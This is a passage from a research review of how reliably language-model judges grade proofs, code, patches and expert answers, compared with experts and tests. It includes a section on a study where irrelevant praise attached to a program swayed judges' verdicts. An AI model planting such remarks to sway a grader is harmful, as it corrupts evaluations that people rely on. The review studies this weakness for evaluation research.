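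In one of Mao and colleagues' cases, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then answer several questions about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini found the mistake and called it a "Major Error", but gave credit for later work that was reasonable for the wrong function and awarded 11 points out of 14. The expert decided that the mistake invalidated the later parts and awarded 2. This exam did not use Gemini's policy, though German law examiners must follow a similar one when an early mistake affects later steps.

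In another case, a student showed that the first three terms of a sequence fit a geometric pattern and concluded that the whole sequence did. They also omitted a term when summing a series. Gemini identified both errors but gave the solution 10 points, while the expert gave it 5.

Mao and colleagues sorted Gemini's 64 large errors in grading student answers by cause. They attributed 26 to differences over how severely to penalize a mistake, 20 to gaps in the logic that the experts took more seriously, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. The second group combines gaps that Gemini missed with gaps that it identified but excused, so the share of student mistakes it failed to find is unclear.

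Scoring policy also explains many of the false positives in Grayzel's experiment. Of the 45 wrongly passed proofs, the experts had scored 32 at 4 or 5 and the other 13 at 3 or less. The judges could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that would have given a proof 5 had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 was a pass. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of the disputed proofs, and it agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decisions often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a candidate may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

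Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs that ProofGrader had misgraded and found that it was too harsh about as often as it was too generous. When it was too generous, it often treated a fatal gap as a minor omission, for instance when a proof used an invalid step to reduce the problem to a simpler one. It also rewarded proofs that resembled the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. When it was too harsh, it sometimes deducted points twice for one flaw or required every small step to be justified.

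A trial can separate the two failures by having both the experts and the judge mark where each error occurs and how serious it is, with the judge doing this before it gives a score. Mahdavi and colleagues' annotators did part of this when they marked the location and type of errors in 90 olympiad solutions. If the judge finds the errors but deducts too little, a more explicit marking scheme may help, although the students' answers suggest it may not be enough. If the judge accepts a step like line 3 of the flawed proof, a rule about how many points to deduct will not help.

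## Agreement with tests and programmers on code

Checking a language-model judge is cheaper on code than on medicine, law or written proofs, because tests can take the place of a paid expert. Researchers can have the judge grade a program by reading it, without seeing the tests, and then count the judge's errors by comparing its grades with the test results.

Judges are useful for code that has no tests or takes substantial resources to run, but a developer with good tests hardly needs one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that testing a change to a large project can require a separate set-up for each task. Grading code by reading it avoids this set-up, but it can be less reliable and is sometimes sensitive to style.

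### What tests miss

A test suite checks only the inputs its writer thought of. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, started from 230 Java and 230 Python problems in the CoderEval benchmark. On 20 of the Java problems and 39 of the Python problems, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests. On another 26 Java problems, a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed value such as zero, passed every test. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that the test code in a released version of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, defined its checks but never ran them.

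Even good tests measure only behaviour. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), AI agents repaired crashes in the Linux kernel, but some of their patches stopped the crash that the test triggered without correcting the underlying fault. A project's maintainers also consider readability and future upkeep when they decide whether to merge a patch. In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) list usefulness and good practice among the qualities that automatic measures handle badly, and for these, programmers' opinions are the standard. Of the 42 studies they reviewed, 27 had judges grade generated code, eight covered summaries of code and five covered patches.

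### A wrong program that reads well

This Python function is meant to return the length of the longest run of equal neighbours in a list:

```
def longest_run(items):
    best, run = 0, 1
    for i in range(1, len(items)):
        if items[i] == items[i - 1]:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 1
    return best
```

For the list [4, 4, 4, 2], the count reaches 3, the 2 ends the run, and the function correctly returns 3. For [2, 4, 4, 4], it returns 1 instead of 3, because it updates `best` only when a different item ends a run and so ignores a run at the end of the list. The obvious fix, returning the larger of `best` and `run`, gives 3 for this list but changes the answer for an empty list from the correct 0 to 1.

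Every line of the original does what it appears to do, but a step is missing. A reader who checks the code line by line may miss this fault, but running the function on the second list reveals it immediately.

A judge can get a similar result by choosing an input that exposes the fault and tracing it through the code by hand. In Farrag's study, Claude Haiku did this with a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor. It traced the inputs 35 and 21 to 14 and 21, then noticed that the function would keep calling itself with 14 and 21 forever. Tracing fails if the judge picks an input that doesn't expose the fault or guesses at a step. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models checked patches by reading code, and some errors arose because the model assumed what a function did without tracing it.

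### Eight older models on Java and Python functions

After removing the problems with bad tests, Crupi and colleagues had eight models write solutions to the other 374. The same models then graded 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, including the human-written reference solutions. The judges saw a description of the task and one function, with no tests or reference to compare it against. GPT-4-turbo was the best of them:

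| | Right functions accepted | Wrong functions accepted | Kappa with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Python | 46% | 35% | 0.10 |

The smallest models were close to guessing. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of errors from all eight judges. When a judge accepted a wrong function, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that it had overlooked a bug, such as a missing check for empty values. When a judge rejected a correct function, the most common reason (33%) was that it had invented a fault. Some judges criticised statements that did not appear in the function.

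GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods but only 28% of all correct methods. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. Problem difficulty could also explain the gap, because the human solutions covered every problem, while the models' correct solutions covered only the problems that a model had solved.

Bugs that researchers plant are much easier to find than the mistakes models make themselves. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted, then planted a small bug in one copy of each and rewrote another copy without changing its behaviour. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the buggy Python copies and accepted 64% of the rewritten ones, so its J was 0.61, compared with 0.11 on the original Python functions. Some of the improvement comes from using only functions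 that GPT-4-turbo had already graded correctly.

### Newer models and corrected labels

Current models score higher than this, at least on short programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o, and found that they often rejected correct programs. They did so most often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, rejecting an average of 60.7% of correct programs by Farrag's calculation.

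Farrag repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under the same prompt and scoring, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. Many of those labels were wrong, and Farrag found inputs that broke 79 programs whose labels had passed an earlier check. With the labels fixed, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs, or 3.7% when the prompt asked only for a verdict. They accepted about 1% of incorrect programs with either prompt.

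Farrag looked for such inputs only in programs that a judge had rejected, so the search could raise the judges' scores but not reveal faults they had all missed. The wrong programs were also short and contained planted bugs. The fall from GPT-4-turbo's 50% to about 1% therefore reflects easier bugs as well as better models.

On this kind of material, current judges are more likely to reject correct work than to accept faulty work, the reverse of the usual pattern. Farrag cites a similar result from Mahmud, who had 12 current models review circuit designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, but 11 of them accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

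### Choosing between two programs

Mistakes that models make on their own are a harder test for judges. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected such mistakes for *CodeJudgeBench* from models' answers to 1,055 programming-contest problems. They sampled several programs for each problem, ran the tests, and paired a program that passed with one that failed. They discarded problems on which all the programs passed or all failed.

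The result was 5,352 pairs for three tasks. In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge picks the right program. In code repair (2,409), it sees a faulty program with its error message and picks the right fix. In test generation (840), it sees two test cases, each an input with a proposed output, and picks the one whose output is right. The judges had to work out their own answer before choosing, and they graded each pair in both orders. Random guessing would score 50%.

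| Judge | Reasoning model | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

Reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before answering, did much better. On all three tasks, Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times as large and which Meta trained specifically as a judge. All 26 judges in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher than 82%.

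When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, on code-generation problems, it picked the correct one in 98.9% of easy pairs and 62.2% of hard ones. This is weak evidence that judges fail on hard problems, because Jiang and colleagues called a pair hard if few of the strongest judges had graded it correctly. Comparing results by which model wrote the programs is more informative. Twelve judges averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger programmer. Gemini's mistakes may be subtler, but its pairs also come from harder problems, since a pair requires a problem the model sometimes got wrong. Judges also have more chances to err when they compare several programs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own code, it preferred the correct program to every incorrect one only 42% of the time.

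Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed least. Scoring each program separately avoids this effect, but when Qwen3-32B did so on a scale from 1 to 5, it gave both programs the same score in 49% of pairs. It scored the right program higher in 39% and the wrong one higher in 11%. Forcing a judge to choose between two programs hides such ties, but a judge used for training must often decide whether a single program is right.

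### Remarks that change the verdict

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used the same pairs to test whether a remark about a program could change the verdict. They attached a one-line note to the first program without changing the code. One note said the program's author communicated in a confident, constructive tone. With this note, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the right program 93% of the time when that program came first and 8% when it came second. It therefore chose the first program about 92% of the time, regardless of which one worked.

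The notes also affected a larger GPT model from OpenAI, but less. When the correct program came first, the model's accuracy on code generation was 80% without a note, 89% when a note called that program a refined revision, and 70% when a note called it extended and highly detailed. To save money, Zhao and colleagues did not test this judge with the wrong program first, so the harm from false praise is unclear. Some notes could also count as evidence, since a human reviewer might reasonably favour code described as edited for correctness, but tone has no bearing on whether a program works.

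Asking a judge twice is not a reliable check on its accuracy, because its verdicts can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. On test generation, the GPT model gave the same verdict both times on 70% of pairs. A note that mentioned rich formatting and trivia raised this share to 82%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 61%.

### Summaries and solution plans

GPT-4-turbo did better when the standard was programmers' opinions. Crupi and colleagues had nine people with computing degrees rate 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, with three raters per summary. On whether a summary covered the function's content, Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. Between GPT-4-turbo and the median human rating, it was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4-turbo, because the median of three ratings is steadier than a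 single rating. In an older collection of ratings by 226 developers, alpha on the same question was only about 0.2, which suggests that clear guidelines help human raters a lot. When GPT-4-turbo was given the same guidelines, its alpha fell to 0.52 for Java and 0.55 for Python.

A reference solution can help a judge grade the idea behind a program. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had models explain in words how they would solve programming-contest problems. Gemini 3 Pro graded these plans using a correct written solution as a reference. An International Olympiad in Informatics medallist graded 22 of them without knowing which model had written each. The judge and the medallist agreed on 18, for a kappa of 0.61. The published figures imply that the judge accepted one of the seven plans that the medallist called wrong and rejected three of the 15 that the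 medallist called right. They agreed on how serious the error was in only three of those seven wrong plans. These rates are very uncertain because they come from one expert and one contest.

The tests provided a second check on the expert's verdicts. None of the seven plans the expert judged wrong led to a working program, while 12 of the 15 judged right did. The other three programs were too slow or crashed, faults that a judge could not have seen from the plan alone.

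### Patches to whole projects

Judges increasingly grade patches that AI agents write for large existing projects. A patch may change only a few lines, but its effect depends on code elsewhere that the judge may not have read. Some judges are given a correct patch for comparison. *Dockerless* (2026) gives four leading models a problem description, a correct patch and the agent's patch, and asks for a score of 1 or 0. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, a judge agreed about 90% of the time with an earlier manual comparison of agents' and developers' patches for 79 kernel bugs.

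*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on patches from 35 versions of a coding agent. The patches were for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests, and the judges graded them without seeing test results. The judges ranked the versions fairly well, and their correlations with the test results ranged from 0.71 to 0.79. However, developers usually need to compare a new version with the one before it. Li made 20 such comparisons with each judge, and in eight of the 60, the judge's grades indicated a clear improvement that the test results did not establish.

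These mistakes can arise because a judge's error rates change from one version to the next, as they did between the two models in Fiedler's biology test. Here too, correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the comparison's error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

The judges also accepted more failed patches from stronger agents, even on the same issues. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between an agent's capability and the judges' false positive rate. One explanation is that a strong agent's failed patches are nearly right, so their faults are harder to see.

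Faulty tests could produce the same pattern, because working patches that the tests wrongly reject make up a larger share of a strong agent's apparent failures. Programmers would have to review the disputed patches to tell the two explanations apart, and Li's study does not yet include such a review.

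## Grading problems the judge cannot solve

Many of the judges described so far had a reference answer, a marking scheme or a rubric. A judge without any of these has to work out whether an answer is right, and it may have no good way to do that if it could not have solved the problem itself. Reference answers are also scarcest for the hardest problems, which the judge is least likely to solve.

### Splitting a trial by what the judge can solve

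To measure how well a judge grades problems it cannot solve, a tester can add one step to a trial that compares the judge with experts. The judge answers every question before it sees any candidate's answer, and the experts grade its answers the same way they grade the candidates'. The tester then calculates the judge's agreement with the experts separately for the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong.

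A model may solve a question once and fail it the next time, so several attempts per question measure its ability better than one. The experts also have to agree on what counts as a correct answer. On the disputed Thai bar exam answers that Akarajaradwong and colleagues collected, the examiners disagreed too much for a tester to tell whether the writer had solved the problem.

### Finance questions with and without a reference

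Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) split questions about business and finance this way in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations, with a worked answer to each. Each question took about an hour to write and check.

In one question, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 on April 1st 2023 and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The task is to work out how the lease affects the company's accounts for 2023. The reference answer spreads the total of $21,000 evenly, at $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 of that, so it records the other $4,875 as owed. A judge that does not apply this accounting rule might wrongly accept an answer that records only the $3,000 payment.

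Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a test that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, and 15 of the 40 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, when it is 3. Krumdick and colleagues corrected all 15.

Six models each answered the 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer against the reference and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise task, every pair contained one right answer and one wrong one. Each judge was shown each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted the result as a tie if its choice changed with the order.

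The table gives each judge's kappa with the human graders on these pairs. "Solved" and "failed" refer to whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | No reference, solved | No reference, failed | Own answer, solved | Own answer, failed | Expert's answer, solved | Expert's answer, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
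| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o had answered 139 of the 200 questions correctly. When it judged without a reference, its kappa was 0.78 on those questions and 0.30 on the rest. When it used its own answer as the reference, kappa rose to 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly and seemed to fall to 0.16 on the rest, though the confidence intervals for 0.30 and 0.16 overlap. With an expert's answer as the reference, kappa was 0.92 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.83 on the rest.

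GPT-4o's kappa on the second group of questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it graded the same pairs with the expert's answer. The questions therefore had a standard that GPT-4o could apply, but it had lacked the right answer. This counts against the explanation that GPT-4o failed these questions because they are ambiguous, in which case no judge could be expected to agree with experts on them.

This argument is limited because the human graders used the same references and were told to treat them as correct. If a question had two defensible answers, the judge and the graders would both have tended to favour the one in the reference. This probably explains little of the rise, since the professionals had chosen questions with clear answers and checked them repeatedly, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

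Self-preference may also widen the gap between problems the judge solved and problems it failed. When a pair includes the judge's own answer, that answer is the right one if the judge solved the problem and the wrong one if it failed. A judge that favoured its own work would therefore look accurate on the problems it solved and inaccurate on those it failed. The judges did accept their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. But many pairs contain two other models' answers, so self-preference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

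When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time without a reference answer, its kappa was 0.46 on questions it had solved and 0.16 on questions it had not. A second prompt gave similar results. Across all the questions, the small Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.63 when given an expert's answer, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without one.

All five judges are old, and a current model would probably answer most of these questions correctly. Its overall agreement with the experts would then be higher, but mainly because it would fail few questions. Showing that newer models grade well on questions they cannot answer requires questions hard enough for them to fail. The expert labels from *No Free Labels* are public, so a tester can repeat the split with a newer judge and add harder questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala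 in which judges without a reference still tended to give wrong answers too much credit.

### What a wrong reference does

Krumdick and colleagues also tested bad references. They edited the experts' answers to contain a mistake that changed the result, and in another test they supplied the reference for a different question. The kappas below combine all five judges, on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

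| Reference | Questions the judge solved | Questions the judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Expert's answer with a mistake added | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Reference answers from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as the experts' once people had confirmed that GPT-4o's were right. An expert therefore does not have to write every reference, but someone still has to check each one.

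A wrong reference answer cut the judges' kappa from 0.56 to 0.22 on questions they could solve, mostly because they rejected correct answers that did not match it. It made no clear difference on questions they had failed, because agreement was already low.

Judges do not always follow a reference that conflicts with their own knowledge. In one case, GPT-4o pointed out that the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and a US retirement account, and it accepted the candidate's correct answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested the opposite situation by replacing the original reference with an answer that the judge already treated as correct. The judges applied the replacement almost as accurately as the original. A judge's own knowledge can therefore protect it from a faulty reference, but not when the judge would have made the same mistake.

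### Earlier tests on hard questions

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluating answers to a problem requires solving it. Their benchmark, KUDGE, includes pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to multiple-choice science questions in Korean and English. The easy pairs use school and college questions, and the hard pairs use graduate-level questions from GPQA.

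Llama 3.1 405B was the best judge on the hard pairs. In English it chose the right answer in 83% of the easy pairs and 65% of the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. No judge exceeded 70% on the hard pairs in either language. There were only 99 hard pairs per language, so the 65% has a margin of error of about nine points.

Son and colleagues split the questions by difficulty and did not check which ones each judge could answer. The answers also came from different models, a small Korean-English model for the easy pairs and GPT-4o for the hard ones. GPT-4o's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

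Reward models output a score without any written reasoning. The largest one chose the right answer in 81% of the easy pairs and about 10% of the hard ones. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so a result of 10% means that something about the wrong answers consistently led the model to score them higher. Son and colleagues suggest that these models were too small for such difficult questions, but that alone would not explain a result so far below chance.

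For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They paired a right answer with a wrong one, so both answers came from the same model and had a similar style. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

One of the questions asks how much information a noisy channel can carry. The total power at the output, signal and noise together, is at most 2, and the noise has a power of 1. The signal can therefore have a power of 1, and the capacity is

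½ log₂(1 + 1/1) = 0.5 bits

The wrong answer uses the same formula but takes 2 as the power of the signal:

½ log₂(1 + 2/1) ≈ 0.79 bits

The formula and the arithmetic are both correct, so a judge has to notice that the wrong quantity went into the formula.

GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on *JudgeBench*. The test is especially hard for GPT-4o because Tan and colleagues selected questions that it answered inconsistently. They also counted a judge as wrong if it changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, so a judge that guessed at random each time would be right on about 25% of the pairs.

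### Solving and grading the same question

Like kappa, the F1 score depends on the share of right answers, and candidates usually answer fewer questions correctly when the judge also fails them. A judge's F1 score can therefore be lower on questions it fails than on questions it solves, even if its error rates are the same on both. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, its F1 score is 0.90 when 80% of the answers are right and 0.51 when 20% are.

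Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, split the results of 11 judges by whether the judge had solved the question itself. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge, the judges' F1 scores were between 0.86 and 0.91 on questions they had solved and between 0.33 and 0.55 on the rest. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the different shares of right answers in the two groups. That explanation does not apply to the pairs in *No Free Labels*, because each pair contained exactly one right answer.

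To remove the effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, G records whether the judge solved it, J whether the judge graded the candidate correctly, and A whether the candidate was right. The link between solving and grading, with the candidate's correctness held fixed, is

r(G,J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. They calculated it for each judge on three sets of questions. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never reached 0.5. They conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

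That conclusion is too strong, because two yes-or-no variables can have a low correlation even when error rates differ greatly. Suppose a judge solves 75% of the questions and grades 85% of answers correctly on those and 60% on the rest. The correlation between solving and grading is only about 0.26, yet the judge misgrades 15% of answers to questions it solves and 40% of answers to questions it doesn't. These error rates are more useful than the correlation to someone deciding whether to trust a grade.

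Lin and colleagues also found that every judge accepted too many answers. The judge-truth gap, the share of answers a judge accepts minus the share that are right, was 1 to 7 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 11 to 22 points on MMLU-Pro.

When judges were given their own answers as references, how well they graded depended much more on how well they solved the problems, and the partial correlation rose above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro, however, this improved grading only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions. This is consistent with *No Free Labels*, where GPT-4o's own answers helped it grade questions it had solved but not the others. Commit-first judging, in which the judge writes down its own answer before using the candidate's, should carry the same risk.

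### Harder problems and stronger authors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did not find that judges accepted more wrong answers as problems became harder, a pattern we would expect if grading required the ability to solve the problem. They had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge its own and the others' answers without a reference answer. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, with 64 attempts per model.

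On harder problems, the judges accepted fewer of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend. They seem to reject right answers because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results, which fails when their own solution is wrong. Among the right answers that judges rejected on hard problems, a separate model found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39% of cases, which leaves most of the rejections unexplained.

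The false positive rate depended much more on which model had written the answer. As a judge of mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so harder problems cannot explain the difference. Wrong answers by weak models often contained contradictions or obvious slips, while those by strong models were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong result.

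Li found that judges accepted more failed patches from stronger coding agents, which either subtler mistakes or faulty tests could explain. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in problems with known answers and no test suites, which makes subtler mistakes a more likely explanation. In the Qwen example, however, the judge and the stronger model it graded came from the same family, so they may also have made some of the same mistakes.

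Zhou and colleagues also compared judges of different ability on problems of similar difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were better judges, with correlations above 0.9. On hard problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, the relationship largely disappeared. The average of the judges' accuracy on right and wrong answers levelled off at about 65% in mathematics. On hard reasoning problems it was below 50%, worse than guessing. Replacing a weak judge with GPT-4o therefore helped little on the hardest problems, where a better judge would have been most useful.

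### Mistakes that judge and candidate share

A simple calculation shows how a judge can do worse than guessing. Consider a judge that solves each problem and accepts a candidate's answer only if it matches its own. Let s be the judge's solve accuracy, and let c be the probability that its answer matches the candidate's when both are wrong. If the judge's success does not depend on the candidate's, then

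true positive rate = s

false positive rate = (1 − s) × c

Suppose the judge solves 30% of the problems. If the answers are numbers that could take almost any value, c might be 5%. The judge then accepts 30% of right answers and 3.5% of wrong ones. It errs mainly by rejecting right answers, as Zhou and colleagues saw on hard problems.

Multiple-choice questions have only a few possible wrong answers, and models tend to choose the same ones. The review of medical judges cited a comparison of language models in which c was 60%. At that level, the judge accepts 42% of wrong answers and still only 30% of right ones, which is worse than guessing. The reasoning problems on which Zhou and colleagues' judges did worse than guessing were also multiple-choice.

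Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for shared mistakes in a study of 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a judge helps with a quantity they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points over the model's original 50%. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however good the answers are. In a check with 12 models, the gain predicted fairly well how much accuracy improved when a model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer.

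The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from a different family of models. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers that were their own or came from the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content. Judges accepted more of a candidate's wrong answers the more its solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. Shared mistakes would explain this well. In the channel problem, a judge that also takes 2 as the signal power will get 0.79 bits and accept the wrong answer. But the correlation does not establish that shared mistakes are the cause, because a judge might also prefer familiar wording regardless of the reasoning.

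Another reason self-checking brings only small gains is that some models already check their work while solving, so a second check has less to add. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### Knowledge the judge has but does not use

The large improvement from expert references suggests that judges often lack the knowledge they need. Son and colleagues found that judges can also fail to use knowledge they have. They planted factual errors in 54 good answers to Korean questions and asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the results. Each model identified only 9 of the errors. When each altered answer appeared next to the original, GPT-4o identified 26 and Claude 32.

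The comparison made the task easier by showing which words differed, and both models sometimes invented a reason for their choice. Even so, they must have known enough to recognise many of the errors they had missed when grading the answer alone. Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee good grading either. Mao and colleagues' judges often misgraded high-school work they could have done themselves, and in *QEDBENCH*, GPT-5.2 Pro passed many flawed proofs even with the experts' rubrics.

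One possible reason is that judges trust answers that read well. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave judges two models' answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was right. The larger judges recognised more than 95% of cases where both answers were right, but had the most trouble when both were wrong.

When exactly one answer was right, whether the judges chose it depended heavily on which model had written it. If it came from the model that was better at mathematics overall, some judges chose it almost every time. If it came from the weaker model, in many cases they chose it less than 20% of the time. The judges did not know which models had written the answers, so they must have responded to something in the text.

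Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of the judges' choices from simple features of style, such as common sequences of nouns and verbs. They conclude that judges largely ignore the reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because better models have a recognisable style and are also right more often, so style would partly predict the choices of even a judge that followed the reasoning perfectly. The judges' low success rate when only the weaker model is right is better evidence of a bias, though a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to find.

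The judges reliably identified which of two models was better overall, but using them to choose answers did not reliably improve accuracy. Stephan and colleagues found it more sensible to have the judge solve the problem too and take the majority among the three answers.

### Tasks where checking is easier

On some tasks, a judge can check answers that it would have trouble finding. Lu and colleagues compared how well models solved and checked nine kinds of problem. Checking had the clearest advantage over solving on Sudoku, the logic puzzle 3SAT, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder AIME competition. The advantage was smaller for general knowledge, social science and natural science questions.

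In 3SAT, the solver must assign true or false to a list of variables so that every condition in a long list holds. Finding such an assignment may mean trying an enormous number of combinations, but checking one only requires going through the conditions once. School mathematics often allows a similar shortcut. In one GSM8K problem, a farmer has sold 3/5 of his land and has 12.8 hectares left, and the solver must find how much he had at first. A judge can check the answer of 32 by calculating 2/5 of 32, which is 12.8. The same check rules out 20.8, the answer a model gave in Stephan and colleagues' study.

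Matrix multiplication has a well-known checking shortcut, which is to multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and see whether the results match. Lu and colleagues say that matrix multiplication offers no shortcut and put it in the group without a checking advantage. Checking can still be as much work as solving if the judge doesn't use the shortcut. The AIME results also need some caution, because some models may have seen similar problems in training.

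A judge can rarely take a shortcut when checking a factual answer. It cannot work out whether two drugs interact or a statute is still in force by rereading the answer, so it needs either the same knowledge as the writer or a source to consult. Its performance on Sudoku and school mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how it will do in medicine or law.

Many expert questions require both kinds of checking. In the lease example, any competent judge can confirm that nine months at $10,500 a year comes to $7,875, but judging whether the company should have spread the cost evenly requires knowledge of the accounting rule.

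## Helping a judge that cannot solve the problem

The simplest way to help a judge with the lease question is to give it the finished answer. Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer greatly improved its grading of questions it had failed. But someone has to write and check an answer to every question, and the judge has to follow it.

### When the judge overrides the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* measured how well 13 judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers took questions from four sets, replaced each reference answer with a different one, and wrote a candidate answer to match each version of the reference. A judge that grades against the reference should accept only the candidate that matches it. One question asks where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from. When the reference changed from "England" to "Paris", a judge marked the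 answer that the tea came from Paris as incorrect.

The table gives accuracy on one of the four sets, where each replacement is of the same kind as the original, such as one person for another. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.7% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% |

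GPT-5 did worse, at 77.2%, when the replacement was the wrong kind of thing, such as a place instead of a person. More explicit instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss in the table from 37 points to 23, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss slightly.

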